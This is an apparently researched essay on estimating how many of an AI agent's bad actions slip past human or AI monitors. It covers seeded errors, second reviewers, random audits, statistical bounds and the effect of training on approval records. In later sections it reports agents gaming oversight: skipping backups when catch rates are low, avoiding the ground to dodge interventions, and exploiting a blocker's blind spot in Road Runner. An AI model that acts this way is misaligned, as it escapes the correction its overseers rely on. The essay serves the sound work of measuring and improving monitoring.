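Capture-recapture assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If some errors are hard for everyone, both reviewers find the same easy ones. Their lists then overlap a lot, which makes it look as if they found nearly everything.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each reviewer finds 50 errors, and about 41 of those are found by both, so together they find 59. The formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, which implies that they missed only 2 errors when they actually missed 41.

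People tend to miss the same things repeatedly. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) tracked the eye movements of 22 people who searched for Ts among Ls. Each display appeared twice, and some displays contained one clear T and one faint one. In those mixed displays, people missed the same T both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. The excess came especially from the faint Ts. When both Ts were clear, people missed the same T twice about as often as expected by chance.

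This experiment tested whether one person would miss the same letter again, but didn't test whether a second person would also miss it. A faint letter is harder for anyone to see, so if one reviewer missed it, a second would probably be more likely than usual to miss it too. Two reviewers may also tend to miss the same subtle errors by an agent.

An earlier letter search shows how much this can matter. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports a condition in which people missed 41% of the targets the first time and 36% the second. They missed 20% both times, compared with the 15% expected if the misses were independent. So out of every 100 targets, they found 59 the first time, 64 the second time and 43 both times. From those counts, capture-recapture would estimate that there were 88 targets and that people missed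 8 of them both times, when there were actually 100 and they missed 20 both times.

*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) derives a formula for the share of targets that a person would miss every time. For these numbers it gives 12%, which is the share that capture-recapture leaves out. A developer can use the same idea to test whether two reviewers miss errors independently, by giving both the same seeded errors and comparing the share that both miss with the share expected by chance.

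Two people may be less likely to miss the same errors than one person who looks twice. Wolfe and colleagues found no particular displays that most people missed, although their study was probably too small to detect any but the most extreme cases. They also suggest that the second reader could be an AI. In Anthropic's swapped-prompt study, treating the testers and the classifier as two reviewers gives an estimate of 978 dangerous commands, 7% below the true 1,053. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might do worse, because whatever caused the agent's mistakes could also stop the reviewer from recognising them.

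Using more reviewers also makes the estimate more accurate. Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on inspections of software requirements documents whose defects they already knew. The estimates were generally too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had typical errors of 5–16%. Few developers would pay four people to review every action, but they could pay them to review a small sample.

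### Auditing a random sample later

In a delayed audit, an auditor takes a random sample of approved actions and investigates each one thoroughly. They can run tests, read the surrounding work and see what happened afterwards. For example, deleting a file that looked unimportant on Monday may have caused a failure by Friday. The audit doesn't affect how the monitor works, provided the monitor doesn't know which actions the auditor will pick.

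In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the monitor stopped 80 bad actions and approved 9,920 actions, 20 of which were bad. An auditor who examines a random 500 of the approved actions will find one bad action on average, and more than a third of the time will find none. Even if the auditor finds none, as many as about 0.6% of the approved actions could be bad, which would mean 60 misses and a miss rate of 43%. Finding no bad actions in a sample of 500 is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is doing well.

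Auditors can find more errors for the same amount of work by sampling risky actions more heavily. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed errors are among 500 actions that deleted or overwrote data. An auditor who examines all 500 will find those 15 errors. Auditors still need to sample the other actions, because otherwise they would count only the kinds of error they already suspected, and they need to give each error found there more weight.

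Auditors miss errors too. Bad actions are even rarer among approved actions than among all actions, and the monitor has already missed each of them. Working more slowly and with better evidence should help, but an auditor who has checked 400 harmless actions in a row may well become less careful. Adding seeded errors and some actions that the monitor stopped to the sample would make errors less rare and show how many the auditor misses.

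### Comparing the costs and biases

The cost of each method depends on how rare errors are. Here is roughly how much work it takes to estimate a catch rate of 70% to within 5 points. The figures assume that the second reviewer also catches 70% of errors, that the auditor catches all of them, and that the audited sample comes from a much larger record:

| Method | 1% of actions are bad | 0.1% of actions are bad |
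|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 323 seeds | 323 seeds |
| Second reviewer | 46,000 extra reviews | 461,000 extra reviews |
| Random audit | 22,000 thorough checks | 226,000 thorough checks |

Only seeding remains practical as errors become rare, because the developer can make as many seeds as they need. The other two methods depend on the agent making real errors. They are more practical for an early version that still makes many errors, or for a small group of risky actions.

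All three methods are more likely to understate the miss rate than to overstate it. Seeded errors tend to be too easy to spot and too common, two reviewers overlook the same errors, and auditors miss some of what they are looking for. The methods could agree because the hardest errors escape all of them. Apart from random error, it is safest to treat each result as a lower limit on the true miss rate, with exceptions such as when seeded errors are harder to spot than the agent's real ones.

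The methods work best together. Seeded errors can measure the catch rate for known kinds of error, while a small audit of risky actions can reveal kinds that the seeds don't cover. Errors found in the audit can then become new seeds.

### When a measurement has gone wrong, and when to repeat it

A very high catch rate is a reason to check the seeded errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of the planted threats over the four years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but we can't tell which from the data. When the average catch rate approaches 90%, Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the images, starting with the easiest. For an agent, the clearest warning would be that monitors catch more of the seeded errors while audits still find as many missed errors as before.

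Seeding may also change how monitors treat the agent's own actions. A developer can test this by seeding only in randomly chosen weeks. If monitors stop more of the agent's own actions in those weeks, the seeds are making them more suspicious, and results from those weeks don't apply to weeks without seeds. The estimate is also suspect if users report more errors than it allows for.

Missing data can be just as misleading. GAO found that some US airports did not report test results as required between 2009 and 2014, and that the results of one undercover testing programme were unreliable. If the monitors or teams with the worst results are the least likely to report them, the average will look too good.

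A developer should repeat the measurement whenever the agent, its permissions or the way people approve its actions changes substantially, since each can change how common errors are and what they look like. Detecting a large fall in the catch rate can take fewer than 323 seeds. If the rate falls by half, from 70% to 35%, about 28 seeds before the change and 28 after it give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At one seed per 100 actions, that is 2,800 actions before the change and 2,800 after. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 seeds before and 350 after.

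A small check after every new version would therefore reveal a collapse in the catch rate but not a gradual decline. To detect a gradual decline, the developer has to keep seeding errors at a steady rate and compare longer periods, such as half-years. If they make the seeded errors harder to catch, they should save some unused ones from the original set for the comparison. Otherwise they can't tell whether the catch rate fell because the monitor got worse or because the errors got harder.

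## Estimating an agent's true error rate from its approvals

A developer who has measured a monitor's miss rate can use it to estimate how many bad actions the agent took. The developer can use the same arithmetic to test whether safer agents produce noisier approval data, as the low-prevalence effect seems to imply. They do, but only in some senses of "noisier".

Let p be the prevalence of bad actions, m the monitor's miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Then

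stop rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

missed errors, as a share of all actions = pm

contamination = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

evidential weight of one approval = m / (1 − f)

The last quantity is the rate at which the monitor approves bad actions divided by the rate at which they approve harmless ones. Multiplying the odds that an action is bad by this ratio gives the odds that it is bad after the monitor has approved it. Approval is strong evidence that an action is fine when the ratio is near 0, and no evidence when the ratio is 1, because the monitor then approves both kinds of action equally often.

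Here are the results for 10,000 actions if the monitor never stops a harmless one. The miss rates of 7% and 30% come from the 2005 experiment in which people searched for tools. The 50% rate is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Peltier and Becker cite miss rates of 40% or more in laboratory searches with prevalence of 10% or less, and as high as 95% among baggage screeners.

| Prevalence | Miss rate | Bad actions | Stops | Missed errors | Contamination | Weight of one approval |
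|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 350 | 6.5% | 0.07 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.5 |

If "noisier" means that more of the approvals are wrong, the claim is false here, because missed errors fall from 350 to 30 to 5 and contamination falls too. Diagnostic tests show the same pattern. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the more doctors can trust a negative result. That rule assumes that the test's miss rate stays roughly constant, but in the table contamination falls even though the miss rate rises sevenfold.

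The claim is true if "noisier" means that each approval is weaker evidence about the action. When 50% of actions are bad, an approval lowers the chance that an action is bad from 50% to 6.5%. When 0.1% are bad, an approval lowers that chance from 0.1% to 0.05%. Almost all approved actions are then harmless because the agent rarely takes bad ones, and 99.9% would be harmless even without a monitor.

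The estimate of the error rate also becomes less precise, because it is based on fewer stops. With 70 stops and a catch rate of exactly 70%, the agent's underlying rate is probably between 78 and 126 bad actions per 10,000. With 5 stops and a catch rate of exactly 50%, it could be anywhere from 3 to 23.

An approval can become weaker evidence that an action is good even if the monitor doesn't change. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, with a fixed threshold for being ill. If the population average falls, fewer people are ill, and those who are tend to be closer to the threshold. The same test then misses a larger share of them, and a negative result is weaker evidence of health. Training could have this effect on an agent by making all of its behaviour slightly better, so that most of the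 remaining bad actions are borderline.

### When more errors get through

Suppose training makes errors k times rarer. The number of missed errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a factor of more than k. The miss rate did not grow that much in the 2005 experiment, where k was 50 and the rate only quadrupled. But if errors fall from 100 to 50 and the miss rate triples from 20% to 60%, the number of missed errors rises from 20 to 30.

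Airport Scanner players came closer to this condition than the people in the 2005 experiment. They missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the cut-offs were the actual frequencies, players would miss 8 of the 100 copies of a common item in 10,000 bags and 11 of the 15 copies of a rare one. But the common items appeared more often than their cut-off and the rare ones less often than theirs, so players may still have missed fewer copies of a rare item than of a common one.

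The number of missed errors can't keep rising as an agent improves, because the miss rate can't exceed 100%. If a monitor starts by missing 7% of errors, the number missed could stay above its starting level until errors become about 14 times rarer. If the monitor starts by missing 50%, it could stay above that level only until errors halve. Once errors have fallen by a larger percentage than the monitor's original catch rate, fewer get through than before, even if the monitor stops watching. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so with monitors like them, a 14% reduction in the agent's errors is enough to guarantee that fewer get through.

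However, all of this applies to a fixed number of actions, and people tend to give a better agent more to do. As prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1% in the table, missed errors fall from 30 to 5 per 10,000 actions. If the company also runs more than six times as many actions, total missed errors rise.

### How stops exaggerate improvement

As prevalence falls from 50% to 1% in the table, bad actions become 50 times rarer but stops become 66 times rarer. With no false alarms, the size of this exaggeration is

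(fall in stops) / (fall in bad actions) = old catch rate / new catch rate

which is 93/70 here, or about 1.33. From 1% to 0.1%, stops fall 14-fold and bad actions 10-fold, an exaggeration of 1.4.

If the catch rate fell from 93% to 70% for some other reason, such as fatigue, stops would fall by a quarter even if the agent had not improved. Errors could rise by a third without changing the number of stops.

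Correcting both counts with the same catch rate doesn't solve this problem. If the developer divides both 4,650 and 70 by 93%, the estimates are 5,000 and 75 bad actions. The second estimate is too low, and the apparent improvement is still 66-fold.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake with AI models that grade other models' answers. Researchers can measure such a judge's error rates on answers that people have also graded, then use those rates to correct its scores. Fiedler shows that reusing one model's correction for another creates a bias proportional to 1/J, where J is 1 − m − f, so the bias is largest for poor judges. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Reusing the correction in a comparison of the two models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

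The developer therefore needs a separate catch rate for each version of the agent they compare. If that is too expensive, they can report a range for the change in errors. For example, if stops fall by 60% and the catch rate was 80% but could now be anywhere from 40% to 80%, then errors fell by between 20% and 60%.

### Correcting for false alarms

False alarms can instead make a record understate the improvement. Suppose the monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions. It then makes about 80 stops when 1% of actions are bad, and 15 when 0.1% are bad. Bad actions have fallen tenfold, but stops have fallen only about fivefold because 10 of the remaining 15 are false alarms.

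Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. In one of their examples, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it if the true accuracy is higher. Similarly, a monitor with false alarm rate f and miss rate m stops more actions than are actually bad whenever the share of bad actions, p, is below f/(f + m). With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 50%, this happens when fewer than 0.2% of actions are bad.

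Lee and colleagues correct the bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If s is the stop rate, then

estimated p = (s − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the 15 stops, this is (0.15% − 0.1%) / 49.9%, or 0.1%, which is right. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, f. If the developer thought f was 0.15%, they would conclude that the agent had made no errors. If they thought it was 0.05%, they would estimate 20 bad actions instead of 10. To measure f to within 0.05 percentage points, they would need to show the monitor about 15,000 actions known to be harmless.

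It is much easier to investigate the 15 stops and count only those that were right. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of methods for showing that herds or countries are free from an infection, describe this as normal practice for rare diseases in cattle, where vets follow up each positive test until they have confirmed or refuted it. The developer can then use a simpler formula, in which n is the number of actions:

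estimated p = confirmed stops / (n × catch rate)

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, show how large the correction can be when a check misses most errors. They studied an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check caught roughly a fifth of the problems human reviewers found. If such a check flagged 10% of conversations, the true share with a defect would be between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because they assumed the false alarm rate, and their catch rate is based on recurring kinds of problem rather than individual conversations.

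### A record with no stops

If a monitor made no stops, the formula gives an error rate of zero. That is a poor estimate, because an agent that makes errors will sometimes get through a batch without the monitor catching any.

A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be without making such a record very unlikely. If d is the catch rate, each action has a probability of pd of being bad and being caught. The probability that the monitor catches nothing in n actions is (1 − pd)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about

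upper bound = 3 / (nd)

With perfect detection, this becomes 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Here are the bounds for 1,000 actions with no stops:

| Catch rate | 95% upper bound on prevalence | Bad actions per 1,000 at that prevalence |
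|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 70% | 0.43% | 4 |
| 13.6% | 2.2% | 22 |

Anyone who ignores the misses will therefore be too confident. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) reached the same conclusion in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* about software that passes a long series of tests when the testers may have missed some failures.

The bound is the prevalence at which only 5% of such records would contain no stops. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true prevalence is lower. Meletis and colleagues describe the same reasoning in veterinary medicine, where officials choose a low prevalence and calculate how likely their tests would be to miss the disease entirely. Suppose a developer wants to rule out that 0.5% of an agent's actions are bad. If the monitor catches 70% of bad actions, only 3% of 1,000-action records would have no stops,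 so a record without stops is good evidence against that rate. If the monitor catches 13.6%, about half of the records would have no stops.

If a monitor misses every error, even a long record of approvals puts no bound on the agent's error rate. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automated check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues found that the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the check.

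### How sure the developer is of the catch rate

The table treats the catch rate as exact, but developers estimate it from a limited number of seeded errors. Green, in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, accounts for this kind of uncertainty by using a distribution of plausible values instead of a single one. Suppose a monitor caught 3 of 20 seeds. If the catch rate were exactly 15%, the bound for 1,000 actions would be 2.0%. Using a distribution, as Green does, raises the bound to 3.2%. For a monitor who caught 14 of 20 seeds, the bound barely changes, from 0.43% to 0.44%. Uncertainty matters more for the poor monitor because their true catch rate could easily be half the estimate.

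More actions don't always help. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor isn't reading the requests at all, a record without stops has at least a 10% chance of occurring however bad the agent is, so the developer can never reach 95% confidence. Ammann and colleagues similarly found that testers can't make their confidence as high as they like without very strong assumptions about how they detect failures.

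A long record without stops can be a reason to doubt the monitor. A monitor who wrongly stops 0.2% of harmless actions would make about 20 needless stops in 10,000. The chance of making none is about one in 500 million. If their record has no stops at all, they have probably changed how they work, and the developer shouldn't use their old catch rate.

The bound also holds only if errors occur independently. An agent that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake throughout it, so 50 actions from one task provide less evidence than 50 actions from different tasks. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the standard adjustment for animals that live in herds. It divides the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of members in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 tasks of 50 actions each and a correlation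 of 0.05, the 1,000 actions count as about 290 independent ones. At a catch rate of 70%, the bound rises from 0.43% to about 1.5%. This adjustment is rough, and the right correlation for an agent could be much higher or lower.

### Using the bound in decisions

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper bound as the error rate, even out of caution, can backfire when the number is used in later decisions. It recommends combining the record with whatever else is known.

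For example, suppose earlier versions lead a developer to expect that about 1% of a new agent's actions are bad, with lower rates more plausible than higher ones. If their uncertainty follows an exponential distribution, the expected error rate after n actions without a stop is about 1/(100 + nd), where d is the fraction of bad actions the monitor catches. After 1,000 actions, that is 0.13% if the monitor catches 70% of bad actions and 0.42% if the monitor catches 13.6%.

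If the old agent has a well-measured error rate of 0.3%, the new agent's upper bound of 0.43% would be a reason to keep the old one. But with a 70% catch rate, there is about a 91% chance that the new agent is better. That probability depends on the developer's initial expectation, so they should check whether other reasonable expectations lead to the same decision.

### When the catch rate depends on the error rate

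The bound on the agent's error rate is harder to calculate if monitors catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. To rule out an error rate of 0.1%, the developer needs to know what share of errors the monitor would catch at that rate. A test in which errors are much more common would overestimate that share.

Suppose the catch rate is 70% at 1% prevalence and falls by 20 percentage points with each tenfold drop, which matches the 50% assumed at 0.1%. The bounds for records with no stops are then:

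| Actions without a stop | Bound if the catch rate stays at 70% | Bound if it falls with prevalence | Catch rate at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43% | 0.47% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.043% | 0.065% | 46% |
| 100,000 | 0.0043% | 0.010% | 30% |

The correction is small for a short record but more than doubles the bound for 100,000 actions. Longer records still lower the bound, but by less than the simple formula predicts. The last row depends heavily on the assumed curve, because hardly anyone has measured catch rates at such low prevalences.

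If the monitor has correctly stopped some actions, the developer can estimate prevalence by dividing the number of correct stops by the catch rate. Because the catch rate itself depends on prevalence, the developer repeats the calculation with an updated catch rate until the estimate settles. With 5 correct stops in 10,000 actions, an initial catch rate of 70% gives 7.1 bad actions. At that prevalence the catch rate would be only 47%, which gives 10.6 bad actions. With 10.6 bad actions the catch rate would be about 50%, and the estimate soon settles at 10.

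This works because when errors become rarer, there are fewer to catch and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Both changes reduce the number of stops, so each number of stops fits only one prevalence. The method can fail if reviewers broaden what they count as an error when clear errors become rare.

The catch rate can also fall during a single record. In that case, the developer should replace nd in the formula with the sum of the catch rates for all the actions. Suppose the catch rate drops from 17% to 5% at the 50th prompt of a session, a simplified version of the drop among Anthropic's testers. Then 1,000 prompts without a rejection give a bound of 1.8% if they are spread over 20 sessions of 50, and 5.4% if they are all in one session.

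### Severity

An estimate of how many errors got through doesn't show how much harm they did. Meletis and colleagues describe the expected harm from a missed infection as the probability of missing it multiplied by its consequences. A developer can make the same calculation for each kind of bad action and add up the results.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which 90 take an hour each to repair and 10 take 1,000 hours each. A monitor who misses 30% of each kind lets through 30 errors, with an expected repair time of 3,027 hours. After training, the agent makes only 10 errors, but 5 of them are the 1,000-hour kind. If the monitor now misses half of each kind, 5 errors get through, with an expected repair time of about 2,500 hours. Missed errors have fallen by 83%, but expected repair time has fallen by only 17%.

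Severity ratings are useful for sorting errors, but they don't always measure how much damage the errors do. Anthropic graded harmful actions from 0 to 10, with 0 for easily reversed actions such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The leak could easily do hundreds of times as much damage as deleting the rows, so averaging the grades would understate the importance of the worst errors.

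The developer can also apply the bound for a record with no stops to severe errors alone, using the monitor's catch rate for those errors. A short record provides little evidence about rare disasters. If the monitor catches 70% of severe errors, the developer needs about 430,000 actions with no severe error caught to show with 95% confidence that the agent makes fewer than one per 100,000 actions. At 200 reviews a day, one monitor would need more than eight years to review that many.

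## Training an agent on approvals that contain misses

To estimate an agent's error rate, a developer only needs to know how many bad actions the monitor missed. If the developer also trains the agent on the same record, which actions were missed matters too. The agent mostly learns more slowly when the monitor misses every kind of error equally often. But if the monitor keeps missing the same kind, the agent may never learn to avoid that error, and may even learn to make it more often.

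### How training methods treat silence

Some methods don't train on actions that nobody stopped. In HG-DAgger, for example, a person can take over a robot at any time, and the robot learns only from what the person does after taking over. A missed error therefore does no direct harm to the training. But in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out that such a robot can learn to correct its mistakes instead of avoiding them.

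Other methods treat a lack of intervention as approval. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) describes two of these, IWR and Sirius, which train a robot to imitate both the person's corrections and its own actions when nobody intervened, but weight the two differently. *UniIntervene++* (2026) adds that Sirius treats the person's takeovers as evidence of how much they trust the robot. If the person misses an error, these methods make the robot more likely to repeat it.

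In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) also consider unstopped actions "human-compatible", but they worry that errors would build up if the robot imitated these actions one by one. Their method gives a value of +1 to the person's own actions and −1 to the robot actions the person interrupted. An unstopped action gets its value from the situation it leads to, so an error can still score well if it leads to a situation the person seems happy with.

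Korkmaz and Bıyık's own method, MILE, models why the person did not step in. Suppose a robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a mistake would cost more. In the model, the probability that a person takes over is

Φ(value of the person's own action − average value of what they expect the robot to do − c)

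Here c is the effort of taking over, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If c is 2, a person who could do better than the robot by 4 units takes over 98% of the time, but only 16% of the time if they could do better by 1 unit. If the person doesn't take over, the robot was probably not doing much worse than they would have done, but it may still have made mistakes.

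The formula also implies that people will miss rare errors. It assumes they decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action, so their choice depends on what they expect. Suppose one possible action is 10 units worse than the person's own and the others are all just as good as the person's own. If the person expects the bad action half of the time, they could gain 5 units on average by taking over, and they do so 99.9% of the time. If they expect it 1% of the time, they take over 2.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% if they never expect it. The fact that they didn't take over is then almost no evidence about what the robot did that time. Real people can react once a bad action has begun, so the formula probably exaggerates the problem.

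In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, Korkmaz and Bıyık found that their model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. However, the participants intervened 30–40% of the time, so the study is weak evidence about someone who intervenes once a day. The model also assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, which is least likely just after a developer has updated the robot.

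### When people actually step in

In *Q-OIL*, people supervising a simulated robot tended to take over when it stopped making progress, and rarely because of a single bad action. Over about 200,000 steps, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as close in quality to the best available action as its actions at other times.

A model based on recent progress predicted takeovers better than one based on the quality of each action, but neither was accurate. The progress model identified 61% of the steps where people intervened. People intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it picked out, so they usually don't step in even when a robot seems stuck.

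The corrections were also unreliable. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of cases, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as suggestions of what to try, and uses a separate reward for completing the task to learn what works. This is sensible for a robot that has to put a pen in a bowl, but an agent that answers customers' complaints may have no such reward, and its developer would then have to rely more on what the monitor did.

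Silence can also mean that the monitor is waiting. Duan, Jia and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors by agents that use computers and websites. Agents can recover from some errors, so the paper recommends that people intervene only on errors the agent is unlikely to fix. Anyone who follows this advice lets some errors pass on purpose. People also tend to wait when they monitor a student's reasoning. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people stepped in about three quarters of the way through on average, and language models about a quarter of the way through. If silence counts as approval, all the mistaken reasoning before a person steps in counts as approved.

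Some people never object. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people using a web agent on 400 tasks and sorted them into four groups by how they intervened. One group never intervened, so the researchers excluded its data when they trained a model to predict interventions. A developer who trains an agent on silent approvals has the same reason to exclude such people, because they would have stayed silent whatever the agent did.

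### Random misses and systematic misses

If a monitor misses bad actions at random, an agent can still learn to avoid them. In Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, the agent loses 1 point for each intervention. Pronovost and colleagues note that if the monitor has a miss rate of m, the agent loses 1 − m points on average for a bad action, which is a weaker penalty but still discourages the action.

The test was a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft and a program acts as the monitor. With no misses, the agent trained with RLIF landed successfully 66% of the time. That rate fell to 58% when the program randomly missed 40% of its interventions, and to 20% when it missed 99%. Each figure is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Delay did more damage, cutting RLIF's success rate from 62% to 1% in a separate test when the program reacted 32 steps late.

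These miss rates apply to each step, so they aren't comparable with the miss rates of people who search images. If the spacecraft stays in a dangerous situation for 50 steps, a monitor who misses 99% of the steps still has a 39% chance of stopping it. A person who reviews commands usually gets only one chance to stop a dangerous one.

False alarms weaken the signal further. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect automatic checkers, gives the strength of the signal as J = 1 − m − f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that noise mainly slows learning as long as J is above 0. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. If their false alarm rate was 3%, J was about 0.11. Their decisions would still be usable as training data, but the signal would be roughly a tenth of full strength.

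This is only reassuring if the monitor misses all kinds of error equally often and the agent has no other reason to make them. Suppose an agent gains 0.3 points by skipping a backup, because it finishes the task sooner, and loses 1 point if the monitor stops it. If the monitor catches 90% of skipped backups, skipping one lowers the agent's score by 0.6 points on average. If the monitor catches only 20%, skipping one raises the score by 0.1 points on average, and training will reinforce skipping.

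The low-prevalence effect could prevent training from eliminating such an error. In this example, the agent earns more reward by skipping backups whenever the monitor catches less than 30% of cases. If the monitor catches 90% of skipped backups when they are common but a smaller share as they become rarer, training reduces skipping only until the catch rate falls to 30%. Below that rate, training would make skipping more common again.

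A monitor can catch every error they are looking for and still train the agent to do the wrong thing. In another of Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, the program intervened only when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

### A classifier that imitates a person

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment on this kind of training. They wanted an agent to learn Atari games without making a single catastrophic move. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic move before it took effect and replaced it with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over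 from them.

The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker learned this rule from about 120 examples and then prevented every catastrophe. Collecting the examples took

0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes ≈ 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it caused only about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples from an agent like this would take 110 days of continuous watching. That assumes the person catches every catastrophe. If they missed half, it would take 220 days, and the record would also contain 120 catastrophes labelled "safe". Labelled errors are therefore quickest to collect from early versions of an agent, which make errors more often.

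An agent can also return to old errors. After it had mastered Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophic move about once in 100 games. Attempts became much rarer when the researchers switched off learning, which suggests that the network was forgetting what it had learned as penalties became scarce. Developers should probably keep old stops in the training data even when the agent seems to no longer make those mistakes.

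Road Runner was harder. The player is a bird escaping a coyote, and the catastrophe was dying on the first level. However, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker apparently didn't classify this as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

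The researchers then searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

That is a large improvement for 20 minutes of work, but it may not all be due to the corrections. The researchers don't report how many labels were wrong or how many of those were misses. They also didn't retrain a Blocker on the uncorrected labels for comparison, and agents found different loopholes in different versions of the Blocker, so chance may have contributed.

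The procedure also has a weakness that matters more when a monitor misses a lot. The person could stop watching once the Blocker did well on labels it had not trained on, but the same person had produced those labels. If they consistently overlooked one kind of catastrophe, a Blocker that also missed it could still get a perfect score.

### From people's misses to a network's misses

The best evidence that a network inherits misses caused by rarity comes from medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and colleagues report two studies in which people judged whether white blood cells were cancerous.

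The first used data from 96 students, who practised with feedback and then worked without it. They knew what share of the cells in each block was cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

A common way to clean up labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. This helped at most levels of prevalence, but at 10% it raised the miss rate. Majority voting makes the more likely answer more likely still. If each person has a 70% chance of recognising a particular cancerous cell, a majority of seven people will recognise it 87% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority will recognise it only 13% of the time. A developer who asks seven monitors to vote on an agent's actions would catch more of the easy errors than a single monitor would, but fewer of the hard ones.

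The second study was a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. A third of the images people saw were test cells with known answers, and people got feedback only on these. Epping and colleagues varied whether 20% or 50% of the test cells were cancerous, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

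When 20% of the test cells were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the healthy ones. Balanced feedback, in which half of the test cells were cancerous, lowered the miss rate and raised the false alarm rate. Answering with a probability made little difference to individuals' error rates but helped when the researchers averaged nine people's answers, because an answer of "40%" raises the average more than a "no" does.

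The averages were still too low. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the cells that the group rated between 29% and 43% were in fact cancerous. Epping and colleagues corrected this with a formula for the odds:

ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(stated odds) + β

They chose α and β to fit the test cells, whose true answers they knew. A positive β raises every estimate, and α makes the estimates more or less extreme.

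Correcting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60%. Someone who labelled the minimum of 200 images saw only about 13 cancerous test cells, which is too few to fit the formula well. But when the researchers also corrected the group's averages, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. By comparison, combining nine yes-or-no answers gave a miss rate of 28%.

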